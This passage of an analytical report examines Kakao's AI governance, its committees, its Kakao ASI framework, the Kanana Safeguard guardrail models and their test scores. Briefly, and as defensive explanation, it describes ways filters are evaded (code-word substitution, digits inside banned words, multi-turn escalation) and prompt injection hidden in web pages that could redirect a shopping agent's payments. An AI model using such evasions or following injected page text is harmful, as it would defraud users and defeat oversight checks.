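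Kakao gives AI more prominence on its newer sustainability website. The first of its ten priorities is to develop and run AI systems that are transparent, accountable and safe. Compliance comes tenth, in a separate group of priorities. According to the website, the board's ESG Committee also "reviews and approves" non-financial risks. This probably refers to the company's overall list of risks, since Kakao's description of Kakao ASI doesn't mention directors voting on individual releases.

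Corporate governance reports are less useful for learning about AI. Large listed companies in South Korea report on 15 core indicators, covering subjects such as shareholder rights, the board and auditing, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Kakao met 14 of them, Lee reported in June 2026. A company could get the same score whether its oversight of AI was excellent or very poor.

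Korean law generally doesn't require companies to have a dedicated AI committee or directors with AI expertise, Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in the guide's chapter on South Korea. But directors can be liable if they fail to set up or supervise adequate controls for AI risks. Boards of financial companies must also approve standards for internal control and risk management, which may cover biased data and faulty models. KakaoBank's directors therefore have more specific duties to supervise such risks than Kakao's directors do.

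### How a problem could travel upward

Take a shopping assistant that secretly favours the shops that pay the highest commission. Information about it could reach senior people in several ways:

- If Kakao built the assistant, the AI Safety unit could report the problem to the ERM Committee, which could inform the chief executive and the board.
- If an affiliate built it, the affiliate's staff could tell their own chief executive and board. The problem might also appear in the core checklist that the affiliate files with the Technology Ethics Subcommittee.
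- An employee could write to the Compliance and Trust Committee, which accepts anonymous reports. Companies under agreement may not try to identify or punish the person, according to Kakao (2024). The committee could then investigate and make a recommendation.
- The outside experts who advise the subcommittee could propose a group rule on paid recommendations, which might prevent the next case without affecting this assistant.

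The internal routes both lead to Chung, who runs Kakao and chairs the CA Council. In 2024 they also met one level lower, because Kwon Dae-yeol chaired both the ERM Committee and the CA Council's ESG Committee and joined Kakao's board that March, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Board Expands from 7 to 8 Members* reported. Kwon could connect a warning from an affiliate with a similar one at Kakao, but if Kwon underestimated a risk, both routes could fail at once.

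The compliance route joins the others only at a company's board. For the same assistant, Kakao's directors could receive a risk report from the ERM Committee and an opinion from the Compliance and Trust Committee. They would be the first people with a formal reason to compare the two, unless managers had already done so.

### Who outside management could stop a release?

Kakao's board, which has a majority of outside directors, is in the strongest position because it could order Chung to hold back a service. But the directors would need to know about the service before its release, and Kakao's published procedure does not require anyone to tell them. Their independence is also limited. Under the earlier eight-member board, Chung sat on the three-person committee that recommended candidates for outside director, according to Kakao's *Board*. The committee's other two members were outside directors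 and could outvote Chung.

For an affiliate's service, the affiliate's own board has this power, and Kakao's directors could only press it to act.

The Compliance and Trust Committee could recommend delaying a release if it suspected a breach of the law or of compliance duties. It can also call for a decision-making body to be suspended, which might stop that body from approving a release, but Kakao has not explained whether the power could be used this way. The committee would have much weaker grounds to act if an assistant gave lonely users bad advice without breaking any rule. Regulators can also act, though usually after people have used a service, as in the Alipay case.

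### Should legal compliance and AI safety stay apart?

There are good reasons not to make the Compliance and Trust Committee approve AI releases. Its members are mostly experts in law and business who would struggle to judge whether a model had failed too many safety tests, and it planned to meet only once a month. Developers might also treat its approval as proof that a lawful service was safe.

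Engineers may also be more open with colleagues than with a body that investigates misconduct. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw should report it quickly, without first asking a lawyer how to word the report. And the committee would find it harder to investigate fairly if something went wrong with a service it had approved.

But keeping the committee away from AI altogether makes a serious problem easier to hide, because anyone hiding it would have to convince few people outside the company, if any, that the service was safe.

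Legal and technical problems also overlap. Before a launch, a compliance committee should see documents like the internal test that the KFTC cited in the taxi dispatch case, even though the KFTC has so far lost in court. Engineers might read such a test only as a measure of performance and miss the legal risk that a competition lawyer would notice. The AI Basic Act increases this overlap by setting requirements for transparency, safety and human oversight.

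The committee could help without testing models itself. Every three months, Kakao and the affiliates could send it a list of services rated high-risk, the reasons for each rating, and any case in which managers overruled a reviewer. It could then ask for details when a case raised a legal question or when managers seemed to be ignoring warnings. Its existing power to request data might already let it get this information where users' interests are at risk, but with a regular report it wouldn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

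## Was central oversight of AI a response to the crises?

Central oversight of AI was only partly a response to the crises. The crises explain why Kakao built a central risk committee, a stronger group council and an outside compliance committee. But Kakao had written principles on AI since 2018, and generative AI made the subject urgent, so the crises probably don't explain why it began to oversee AI. They did affect how it does so, because by October 2024 Kakao could send AI reviews through a committee it had set up for other reasons.

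Three explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence behind:

- The crises led directly to AI oversight. In that case, executives, regulators or critics should have cited the scandals as a reason, and the new rules should deal with what went wrong, such as a dispatch system that costs some drivers income.
- The crises led to group bodies that later took on AI. Those bodies should have started with other work, with AI arriving afterwards through their existing procedures.
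- Generative AI, international pledges and expected regulation would have led to AI oversight anyway. The rules should then focus on chatbots and similar systems, and companies without Kakao's troubles should have adopted comparable ones at about the same time.

The dates alone don't establish whether central oversight of AI was a response to the crises, because Kakao had so many controversies between 2021 and 2024 that almost any new committee would have followed one within a year.

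| Step | Date | Nearest crisis |
|---|---|---|
| ERM Committee | December 2022 | KakaoTalk outage, two months earlier |
| Rebuilt CA Council | January 2024 | Investigation of the SM Entertainment share purchases, still under way |
| Compliance and Trust Committee | Announced in November 2023 | The same investigation |
| Technology Ethics Subcommittee | April 2024 | Dispute over the choice of a chief technology officer, one month earlier |
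| Kakao ASI | October 2024 | Fine over blocked taxi calls, the same month |

### What Kakao had before

Kakao published an ethics charter for its algorithms in January 2018, more than three years before the disputes of 2021. It calls the charter the first by a Korean company. Kakao dates the later additions to August 2019 (inclusion), July 2020 (children and teenagers) and May 2022 (privacy).

The charter shows that Kakao took an early interest in the subject, but it did not create central oversight. Kakao Mobility began using the disputed acceptance rates in April 2020, more than two years after the charter appeared, and did not adopt the charter as its own policy until 2024. The question is why Kakao moved from written principles to committees, checks and approvals.

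Kakao formed its first group ethics committee in July 2022, three months before the outage, so the outage cannot have caused it. The disputes of 2021 could have contributed, and so could the dispatch case, since the KFTC had already sent Kakao Mobility its formal statement in April 2022. Kakao's ESG report for 2022, *2022 카카오의 약속과 책임*, lists algorithmic transparency as one of the committee's tasks.

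Kakao had other reasons to act in 2022, though. In July it also set up a team for human rights and technology ethics, and during the year it began talking to the UN human rights office every two months about how technology companies should respect human rights. In a letter that does not mention taxis, Hong Eun-taek, then chief executive, included the committee in a list of ESG work that had helped Kakao earn good scores from the agencies that rate companies for investors.

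It is less clear whether the March 2023 guidelines were a response to the crises. Kakao issued these nine principles a month after the dispatch fine, in the same month as reports of the open-chat leak, and about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kakao's writing from that year suggests it was responding to ChatGPT. In the ESG report, Kakao warned that services using such technology could learn from racist or sexist examples, or collect names and account numbers indiscriminately, and that it might then have to suspend those services. It planned to respond with principles for obtaining and using training data.

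Kakao's next steps also fit that concern. It set up an AI policy task force in April 2023 and adopted rules on employees' use of generative AI in June. If Kakao had been reacting mainly to the taxi case, it would more likely have started with rules on ranking and dispatch.

### The ERM Committee

At its developer conference on 7 December 2022, Kakao blamed the outage on the lack of a full backup for the data centre and the absence of a "control tower" to manage the crisis (Lee, 2022). Executives also said they had too few people handling the emergency in its early stages, according to Seon (2022), in *Kakao unveils measures to prevent recurrence of service disruptions*. The ERM Committee started work that month. Kakao later attributed the committee to a need to reorganise how the company responded to risk.

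Kakao's risk tables support the link. In the ESG report for 2022, the entry on outside shocks such as epidemics and war lists restoring services after the fire and creating a company-wide body to deal with all kinds of risk as responses. In the next edition, from June 2024, Kakao added the ERM Committee to the bodies responsible for that entry.

Kakao's main announced remedies for the outage were technical. Choi (2022) reported in *Kakao to Triple Investment in Service Stabilization... Dedicated Team Directly Under CEO* that the company promised to triple its investment in stable services, build more backups and put a dedicated engineering team directly under the chief executive. None of these measures required a committee for all kinds of risk.

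Kakao had also adopted risk management rules during 2022 and put one executive in charge of risk, whom the committee then replaced. Kakao has not published the month in which it adopted the rules. If they came before the fire, the fire may have sped up a reform that Kakao had already started. The ESG report for 2022 also gives two dates for the committee, 2023 in a letter from the chair of the board's ESG Committee and 2022 in the governance section.

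The committee was very probably a response to the outage, at least in its timing. AI had little to do with it, since technology ethics was only one item on a long list of risks. The minutes of the board meeting that adopted the risk rules, and the proposal to replace the executive with a committee, would show how much Kakao had planned before 15 October.

### The CA Council

The Council's predecessor gained its new name and leadership in January 2022, after executives at Kakao Pay had sold their shares. The scandal clearly gave the centre a new task, overseeing executives' share sales. According to Kakao, the rules that followed require an affiliate's executives who want to sell shares to tell the Council in advance how many and when, and then go through a risk check.

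The January 2024 rebuilding came two months after Kakao publicly said it was in a major management crisis. In the June 2024 ESG report, Shina Chung wrote that stakeholders had told Kakao during 2023 that it needed to change. Chung presented the Council's new committees as a way to manage the affiliates' risks more systematically, but did not name a specific case.

Kim Do-young, whom Kakao has chosen to run KakaoX after the planned split, gave a different reason at a press briefing in August 2026. According to Lee (2026) in *Kakao*, Kim said that Kakao ran its own business and also managed subsidiaries, so it needed the Council to oversee companies that operated independently. This is a good explanation of why a coordinating centre existed from 2017, but not of why Kakao strengthened it in 2022 and again in 2024. Kim was also arguing that the group would no longer need the Council after the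 split, and so had a reason to emphasise structure over old scandals.

The crises very likely caused both changes. Kakao did not give AI as a reason for either. The internal proposals for the two reorganisations would show which crisis mattered most and whether anyone expected the Council to deal with AI.

### The Compliance and Trust Committee

The compliance committee is the easiest case, because Kakao named the crisis when it announced the committee. *Kakao compliance committee instructs affiliates to overhaul governance*, a news report from February 2024, describes the committee's purpose as overhauling the "much-plagued IT company". In its June 2024 ESG report, Kakao listed the committee under its efforts to regain trust.

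The committee first met on 18 December 2023. According to Kakao, its goals for 2025 were to improve the companies' compliance systems, strengthen public trust and develop a compliance framework for the platform industry. Neither these goals nor the committee's first recommendations covered AI.

The committee was almost certainly a response to the crises, and setting it up was Kakao's most open admission that something had gone wrong in the group. But Kakao's managers didn't give the committee a role in AI or appoint an AI specialist. This is important because they could have done either if they had thought that poor control of algorithms was a large part of the problem.

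It is less certain which crisis mattered most. The SM Entertainment investigation is the most likely candidate, because it threatened both the founder and Kakao's control of its bank. The papers given to the companies' boards when they approved the agreements in December 2023 should record the committee's purpose. A full list of the committee's agenda items would show whether AI came up later.

### The Technology Ethics Subcommittee

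Kakao set up the subcommittee fourteen months after the dispatch fine, the most recent relevant controversy, and a month before the privacy commission's fine for the open-chat leak. The controversy closest in time, over the appointment of a chief technology officer, had nothing to do with how algorithms treat people.

Kakao said it strengthened the subcommittee's role in response to higher social standards and the responsibility of a technology company. Its 2024 ethics report does not cite any scandal as a reason, though "higher social standards" could be a polite way of referring to three years of criticism.

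Kakao also had good reason to be vague. When the report came out in December 2024, Kakao Mobility was challenging the dispatch fine in court and Kim Beom-su was facing criminal charges. Saying that the group's algorithms had needed stricter control might have helped the other side in the dispatch case. The omission is therefore weak evidence, but it is still some evidence, because Kakao was willing to write about the outage and to call its situation in 2023 a crisis.

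Kakao's description of the subcommittee as a "control tower" is also weak evidence that central oversight of AI was a response to the crises. Kakao had used the same phrase for what was missing during the outage, but journalists and KakaoBank use it for other bodies too.

Kakao rebuilt the Council after the crises, and three months later it placed its group ethics work under the Council and gave that work a stronger role. The subcommittee's place in the group therefore came from that reorganisation.

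The subcommittee's early rules did not originate in the crises. Kakao had finished the tool on which the core checklist was based before it rebuilt the Council. The subcommittee's other early rules, on employees' use of generative AI and on users' overdependence, would not have been an obvious response to the taxi dispute.

The subcommittee most likely got its central position because of the crises, though most of its work came from generative AI. Confidence in this account is moderate. The dispatch case may also have contributed, but there is little evidence that it did. The old committee's minutes from February 2023 to March 2024 would show whether its members discussed the fine, and the proposal for the April reorganisation would show why Kakao thought an exchange of views was no longer enough.

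### Pledges and the AI Basic Act

Outside pressure on AI companies grew quickly in 2024, and Kakao took part in several industry and government initiatives on AI that year. In April, the month it created both the subcommittee and the AI Safety unit, Kakao joined the AI Alliance, a network of about 100 companies, universities and research bodies led by IBM and Meta. It signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May. In November, a month after announcing Kakao ASI, it agreed to work with the government's new AI Safety Research Institute on ways to identify, assess and reduce AI risks.

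The institute's director, Kim Myung-ju, said in January 2025 that the institute would build a risk-management system that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. The plan came too late to have caused Kakao ASI, but it suggests that the government would soon have asked Kakao to do something similar if the company had not already started.

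South Korea's AI Basic Act also came later. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, two months after Kakao announced the initiative. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Kakao therefore had no duties under the Act when it designed Kakao ASI.

Kakao could still have been preparing for AI laws, since it was well placed to know what lawmakers were considering. Its staff sat on several government expert groups in 2024, including one that prepared the AI Safety Research Institute, and Kakao described this work as an early response to changing AI policy around the world.

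The resemblance between the Act and Kakao ASI does not show that Kakao copied a draft of the law. Under the Act, operators of very powerful AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have a risk management system. Many organisations manage risk in this order, and Kakao's own ERM process already had similar steps in 2022. Kakao's small models also probably fall below the computing power threshold for these duties.

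The rules on "high-impact" AI may matter more to the affiliates. They require human oversight of AI used in areas such as loan assessment and the operation of transport systems. KakaoBank therefore had a more direct legal reason to prepare than Kakao did.

The maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) was unlikely to worry either company. It is roughly one five-hundredth of Kakao's fine for the open-chat leak. The science and ICT minister can also order a company to suspend or correct a violation, which could cost it far more. Expected regulation was probably one motive for Kakao ASI, but no public evidence shows how important it was. The influence of regulation is easier to see in the rules that Kakao announced in October 2026, which draw on the government's AI ethics principles.

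### What can the comparison with Naver show?

Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, four months before Kakao ASI. Unlike Kakao, Naver had not suffered a five-day outage, and prosecutors had not charged its founder over a takeover. A large Korean internet company could therefore publish such a framework without going through Kakao's crises.

Naver also left the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee, so a company can bring AI into its general risk management without first having a disaster.

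The comparison with Naver has limits. Naver had its own dispute with the KFTC over its shopping search, so pressure over algorithms may have influenced both companies. Naver had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but Kakao had not, so Naver's reasons for acting may not have applied to Kakao.

Kakao may also have published its initiative partly because Naver had published one, which would be a different kind of outside pressure from a law or an international pledge. A single comparison cannot show what Kakao would have done in a quieter year. It might have adopted a framework later, or a weaker one.

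A better test would compare all six Korean companies that signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge: Kakao, Naver, Samsung Electronics, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Kakao's crises would look less important if the companies with few recent scandals introduced AI reviews at about the same time and with similar powers, and more important if Kakao's reviews were unusually centralised.

### Kakao ASI

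Kakao announced the initiative on 23 October 2024, three months to the day after Kim Beom-su's detention and in the same month as the fine over blocked calls. The developer conference probably determined the date, so the timing is weak evidence that the initiative was a response to these events. Kakao had also created the AI Safety unit six months before the announcement.

Kakao described the initiative as a response to the spread of AI. Kim Kyung-hoon, who led the AI Safety unit, wrote in the 2024 ethics report that generative AI had brought AI to the general public that year and that Kakao had built the initiative because it expected AI to affect society more.

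The June 2024 letter by Chung, Kakao's chief executive, is more useful because it covers both subjects. Chung linked the compliance committee and the Council to governance and the affiliates' risks, and in a separate paragraph linked the new AI Safety unit to a fast-changing "AI era" in which ethics, privacy and data security mattered more. The letter is the company's own account, but Chung wrote it four months before Kakao ASI launched, so the explanation was not invented afterwards.

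Regulators and critics don't seem to have connected the crises with central oversight of AI either. The orders that followed the dispatch case and the outage each dealt with the immediate problem, and the critics of 2022 complained about the group's management in general.

The initiative's design is perhaps the best evidence that it was not a direct response to the crises. Its four risk categories are a poor fit for a system that works as intended at some drivers' expense. Kakao would probably have chosen more suitable categories if it had designed them with the dispatch case in mind.

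The outage, which followed a fire in a battery room, did affect the approval process. It may be part of the reason that the ERM Committee, a group of department heads, now has to approve a chatbot. Kakao says it connected the initiative to the committee so that management could make decisions about AI risks. Without the outage, Kakao might have kept a single executive in charge of risk, and AI reviews might have gone to that person or straight to the chief executive.

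Kakao would probably have introduced some kind of AI safety framework without any of the crises (fairly high confidence). The crises probably influenced who approves a release (moderate confidence), but there is little evidence that a particular scandal prompted the initiative. The documents most likely to change these judgments are the paper that set up the AI policy task force in April 2023, the early drafts of Kakao ASI, and the ERM Committee's minutes from when it agreed to review AI. If they cite the dispatch case or the open-chat leak as a reason to act, the crises had a more direct role than Kakao has acknowledged.

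## What has the system done in practice?

Kakao has written many AI safety policies and built several tools, but it has published almost nothing about decisions that changed because of them. A policy or tool can exist without affecting any service. If reviewers had found that an assistant gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and Kakao had delayed its release for two months to fix it, that would be strong evidence that Kakao ASI works. No public source describes such a case.

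### What the ethics reports record

The group's yearly technology ethics reports are the main record of its policies. The 2024 edition covers the core checklist, the policy on employees' use of generative AI and the principle on user autonomy. The main new policy in the 2025 edition is the Digital Child and Youth Protection Checklist. According to Digital Today, the Technology Ethics Subcommittee drew on three sources for this checklist: the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a UNICEF method for assessing how digital services affect children's rights, and the Korea Communications Commission's self-inspection standards for youth protection officers.

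A checklist based on these sources should make developers think about more than sexual or violent content. The UN convention also covers privacy and rest, so a team building a chatbot for 13-year-olds might have to consider what the chatbot records about them and whether it keeps them up at night. But neither Digital Today nor Asia Business Daily reported how many services had completed the checklist, or whether anyone had changed a product because of it.

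The 2025 edition also describes a training video, a monthly online magazine and appearances at technology ethics forums. Counting such activities would not measure safety. A company could reach a total of 40 with 28 talks and 12 magazine issues, while cancelling a dangerous product would count as only one. The total can also rise when safety gets worse, because a serious incident leads to extra meetings and training.

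In *Bias Detection, Fairness Verification, and Transparency Assurance, AI Guardrails*, Kakao acknowledges that policies alone can't fully ensure that complex AI systems are safe. The company says it checks training data for bias and sets a fairness standard for each use of AI, but it gives no results for any service.

### How Kanana Safeguard works

There is much more public information about Kanana Safeguard, a set of three guardrail models that Kakao (2025) released on 27 May 2025. Anyone can download the models, change them and use them commercially. Each looks for different problems:

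| Model | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | Users' messages and the AI's answers | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Safeguard-Siren | Users' messages | Questions unsuitable for minors, requests for professional advice, personal information, intellectual property |
| Safeguard-Prompt | Users' messages | Attempts to override the AI's instructions or make it reveal them |

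In *AI's self-protection system*, Kakao explains why it built more than one model. Some questions are risky whatever the AI answers. If someone asks whether to disinfect a cut with soju, a Korean spirit, a wrong answer could injure them, so Siren flags the question before the AI replies. In other cases, the risk depends on the answer. If a user asks how to steal from a friend, a refusal is safe but advice on when to take the item is not. The main model therefore judges the question and the answer together.

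A service that uses all three models could work like this:

1. Siren and Safeguard-Prompt check the user's message, and the service can block it or show a warning.
2. If the message gets through, the AI writes an answer.
3. The main model checks the message and the answer, and the service can hide the answer if it is harmful.

Each model returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict includes a code such as S4 for crime. Kakao trained the models to give the whole verdict as one token, the smallest unit of text that a language model produces. This makes the checks faster and cheaper.

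Checking only the answers could miss harmful requests. A user could ask for bomb-making instructions with the word "apple" in place of "bomb", and the answer might look harmless. A user can also easily get around a list of banned words by putting a digit in the middle of the Korean word for "bomb". A language model is more likely to recognise the meaning.

Kakao warns that "safe" only means the model found none of the risks on its list. That list doesn't include emotional dependence or a payment to the wrong person. According to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a description by the AI model hosting company Featherless AI, the main model also doesn't follow a conversation over several turns. Someone could therefore approach a dangerous subject through a series of questions that each look innocent.

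### Training data and test scores

Kakao says that data work took up more than 90% of the time it spent on Safeguard-Prompt. It could not find a Korean collection of attacks that it was allowed to use commercially, so it tried translating foreign ones with a language model. The attacks also worked on that model, which stopped translating properly. Kakao switched to conventional machine translation, but small changes in meaning turned some attacks into harmless sentences. It then used a language model to find these errors and retranslated or deleted the affected examples.

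The foreign collections also had few attempts to extract an AI's hidden instructions. Specialists wrote Korean examples, and a language model generated more. Kakao trained the main model on both human-labelled and synthetic examples. The training data included safe answers to harmful questions, so that the model would learn not to flag every conversation about a crime.

Kakao reports the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags. The formula is:

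F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The main model scored 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test, higher than Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Siren scored 0.926 on its own test, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma, according to Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly missed harmful messages or false alarms. If the main model's precision and recall were both 94.6%, it would miss 54 of every 1,000 harmful messages. With 99% precision and 91% recall, it would have almost the same score but miss 90.

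How often the model's flags are correct also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose half the test messages were harmful and the model wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only 1% of a million real messages were harmful, the model would catch about 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful messages but also flag about 53,000 safe ones. Kakao has not published the figures needed to calculate the actual numbers.

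The comparison with other companies' models also favours Kakao. The company chose the risk categories, made most of the training data and built the test, so only its models had learned its definition of bullying. Kakao's models probably do have a real advantage in Korean. Outsiders can't repeat the internal test, but they can download the models and try them on their own examples.

Kakao decided that blocking ordinary users was worse than letting some attacks through, so at launch it adjusted Safeguard-Prompt to favour precision. It relied on the main model to catch harmful answers that resulted from missed attacks, and planned to improve recall through updates.

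In November 2025, Kakao said it was using its Kanana Safeguard guardrail models across its major AI services. If so, the models have probably blocked many harmful messages, and they are the part of Kakao's safety work most likely to have already affected users. But Kakao has not published how many messages they block or how often they are wrong, and its later announcements don't include new scores for them.

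Kakao signed a memorandum of understanding with KT Cloud, a cloud computing company, on 25 June 2026 (Kakao, 2026). Kakao will first put a model evaluation system, a red-teaming system and Kanana Safeguard on KT Cloud's AI platform. The companies will then try the tools with customers, refine them, and finally build a joint platform for managing them. Customers could find faults that Kakao's staff missed, but the announcement includes no results from customers. So far, the agreement is evidence only that the tools exist and that Kakao wants others to use them.

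### Tests of Kakao's own models

Developers also need to know how a model behaves without a guardrail filtering its answers. Kakao helped create a Korean test for this with the leading science university KAIST, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) and other partners. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's dataset of 11,480 items, which cover 35 risks. About 83% test text, and the rest test images, video and audio.

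Experts wrote the first tenth of the items as examples for paid online workers, who wrote the rest. Three people labelled each item independently. Some items are direct questions, while others give the AI a role to play or lead it towards a dangerous subject over several turns. Kakao tested commercial models with the dataset and reported the results to the team building it.

Two of the 35 risks, overreliance and loss of autonomy, closely match Kakao's tenth principle. The items can show whether an answer encourages a user to depend on the AI, but not whether dependence develops over months.

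Kakao used the 9,560 text items to test two small models, Kanana-2 1.3B and 3B, which it had released on 28 July 2026. Another AI model graded the answers. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives the overall scores, where higher is better:

| Kakao's model | Kakao | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
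| Kanana-2 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Kanana-2 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kim (2026) reported in *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that Kakao made the smaller model by removing parameters from the larger one. Shrinking a model can damage its learned ability to refuse dangerous requests. The equal scores suggest that this did not happen overall, although the two models' strengths differed.

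These scores are the closest thing to a published risk assessment under Kakao ASI, but Kakao ran the test itself, on a dataset it had helped build. The smaller model's lead over Gemma is only 0.02. Kakao hasn't explained whether 0.70 counts as low, medium or high risk.

It is also unclear when Kakao ran the test. Kakao announced the results on 18 August, three weeks after the release. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, said the test was meant to check the models in advance, but the reports don't give its date. Kakao said it would expand routine safety tests before release to all the models it develops and releases publicly. Kakao ASI had already required a risk rating before release since October 2024, but the planned expansion leaves it unclear how thoroughly Kakao had tested its earlier models.

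The only published outside test is the Ministry of Science and ICT's first AI safety evaluation, which covered Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The ministry carried it out with the government's AI Safety Research Institute and TTA, and announced the results on 29 December 2025. The model scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

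This evaluation is better evidence than Kakao's own scores because Kakao didn't run or announce it. But TTA had been Kakao's partner on AssurAI, and the two competing models were well over a year old. Llama 3.1 was also easy to beat. When Lim and colleagues tested four models on AssurAI, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.30 out of 5, while the other three scored between 3.79 and 3.90.

The government tested Kanana Essence after its release, so the result could not have affected Kakao's decision to release it. By August 2026, the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models. Kakao therefore can't be blamed for not getting a routine government test before release, but it could have hired private testers and published their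 findings.

### The privacy review of Kanana

The clearest public example of a review shaping one of Kakao's AI services before launch is the privacy regulator's review of the standalone Kanana app, which used both OpenAI's model and Kakao's own. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, lets companies bring it a service during development and agree on safeguards. Kakao did this with Kanana, and the commission approved the app with conditions in March 2025, as MLex reported in *South Korean PIPC approves Kakao's AI agent messenger service with privacy safeguards* (2025).

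Under the agreed safeguards, OpenAI could not store users' conversations or train its models on them. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI* reports that Kakao would keep the conversations on its own separate servers and remove personal information before sending text to OpenAI's model. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but removing names doesn't make every message anonymous, because a user who describes a rare illness and a small workplace may still be easy to identify.

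The app opened to the public as a test version two months later. The review was about privacy, so it did not establish, for example, whether Kanana gave good advice to a suicidal user. No public account of the review mentions the AI Safety unit or the ERM Committee. Kakao's reviewers may have suggested some of the safeguards before the commission saw them, but the available evidence shows only the regulator's influence.

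The commission's programme had guided 15 services by September 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025). In November 2026, the commission reported on its inspections of six services that had launched after such a review. The technology news site ZDNet Korea reported that all six had put their safeguards in place, and that one had cut how long it kept important personal data by more than 75%. It is unclear whether Kanana was among the six. Kakao ASI has no published equivalent of these inspections, in which someone outside the company checks after launch that it kept its promises.

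### A closure and a complaint

Kakao closed the Kanana app on 15 October 2026, telling users that it was ending its experiment with an independent AI app because the market was changing quickly (박, 2026, *카카오, '카나나' 앱·PC 서비스 10월 15일 종료*). The closure was apparently not for safety reasons. A safety problem could have contributed without Kakao mentioning it, but there is no evidence of one.

Three days before the closure, the Seoul YMCA, a civic group, complained to the privacy commission about a different service, Brand Message, which sends companies' advertisements through KakaoTalk. The group alleged that Kakao matched phone numbers from advertisers with its own user database without users' consent. People had filed more than 132,000 spam reports linked to the service, according to *Civic group files complaint against Kakao over alleged privacy law violations* (Lee, 2026). The commission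 is investigating the allegation, the news site Newsway reported.

Brand Message matches two lists of phone numbers, which doesn't require AI. A review of AI services could therefore miss it, and Kakao could have faced this complaint even if Kakao ASI had worked perfectly.

### Assistants that buy and pay

Kanana Space will be a harder test of the system, because Kakao wants it to send gifts and transfer money for users. Kakao also plans to connect it to outside services. According to *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영"* (박, 2026), some of these connections will link AI agents directly, while others will use agents that operate a computer.

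With a direct link, a shop can limit what the assistant may do, for example to checking prices and placing orders. But an agent that uses websites the way a person does may be able to press any button it finds. It also has to read whatever is on the page, where someone could hide an instruction such as "send the gift to this address instead". This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that slips new instructions into the text an AI reads.

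At a meeting with the industry in September 2026, the privacy commission shared the results of interviews with 15 companies about AI agents, which listed prompt injection among the threats, ZDNet Korea reported.

Kakao's guardrails would only partly help. Safeguard-Prompt mainly classifies what users type, so Kakao would also have to run it on web pages and messages from other people. Kakao's decision to let some attacks through at first is also riskier with an agent. The main model can hide a harmful answer before the user reads it, but that would not recover money the agent had already sent. The user's approval of each payment would therefore become the more important safeguard.

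Kakao is introducing its assistant, Kanana Space, gradually. It first gave access to people who had applied in advance, and it plans to use their feedback to improve the assistant and add more tasks before opening it to many more users in 2027. Kakao also released Kanvas, its tool for teams of agents, to its own employees first. A gradual release limits how many people a mistake can harm, but companies normally introduce products this way, so it is weak evidence that a safety review influenced the plan.

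Kakao also has commercial reasons to move quickly. Chung told investors in November that Kakao would reach its target of 10 million monthly AI users by the end of 2026 and was preparing for more than 20 million daily users by 2030. The group's new checklist, which covers agents, is due to take effect by the end of 2026. The first outside users may therefore have tried Kanana Space before its developers had to complete the checklist. No public source gives the assistant's risk rating or describes a change that the AI Safety unit required.

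### What Kakao keeps private

Kakao does not appear to have published any of the four records that would best show how Kakao ASI works in practice.

| Record | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|
| A completed risk assessment | The Kanana-2 scores, which come without a risk rating |
| A refused or delayed release | None |
| A count of AI safety incidents | None |
| An outside audit of Kakao ASI | The government's test of one model and the privacy review of one app |

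Kakao has good reasons to keep some of this private. A full assessment of Kanana Space could show criminals how to trick it into sending them money, and competitors could learn about features Kakao hasn't announced. Publishing the test questions would also make them less useful, since developers could train a model to answer those questions well without making it safer in general.

Kakao could also argue that a system designed for prevention should produce few refusals. For example, a privacy specialist might persuade developers at their first meeting not to store conversations. The service would then pass its final review, and the specialist's most useful work would not appear in a list of rejected products. Judging Kakao by its refusals could even reward it for letting bad designs reach the final review.

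But a company with useless reviews would have no refusals either. To tell useful reviews from useless ones, outsiders would need to know how many services went through a review and how many had to change before release. Kakao could publish these totals without describing any service. It could also explain a serious flaw after fixing it, as software companies often do with security holes.

Kakao already accepted a greater risk from openness when it released Kanana Safeguard, because attackers can download the models and practise getting past them as often as they like. Kakao presumably decided that the benefits to other developers outweighed that risk.

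## What happens to group oversight if Kakao splits in two?

On 21 August 2026, Kakao's board approved a plan to divide the company into KakaoAI, which would run KakaoTalk and the AI business, and KakaoX, which would hold the stakes in most affiliates. Kakao does not want to keep the CA Council, which includes the Technology Ethics Subcommittee, after the split. At its press briefing on the plan, the company did not say who, if anyone, would then set common AI rules.

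### The plan and its new dates

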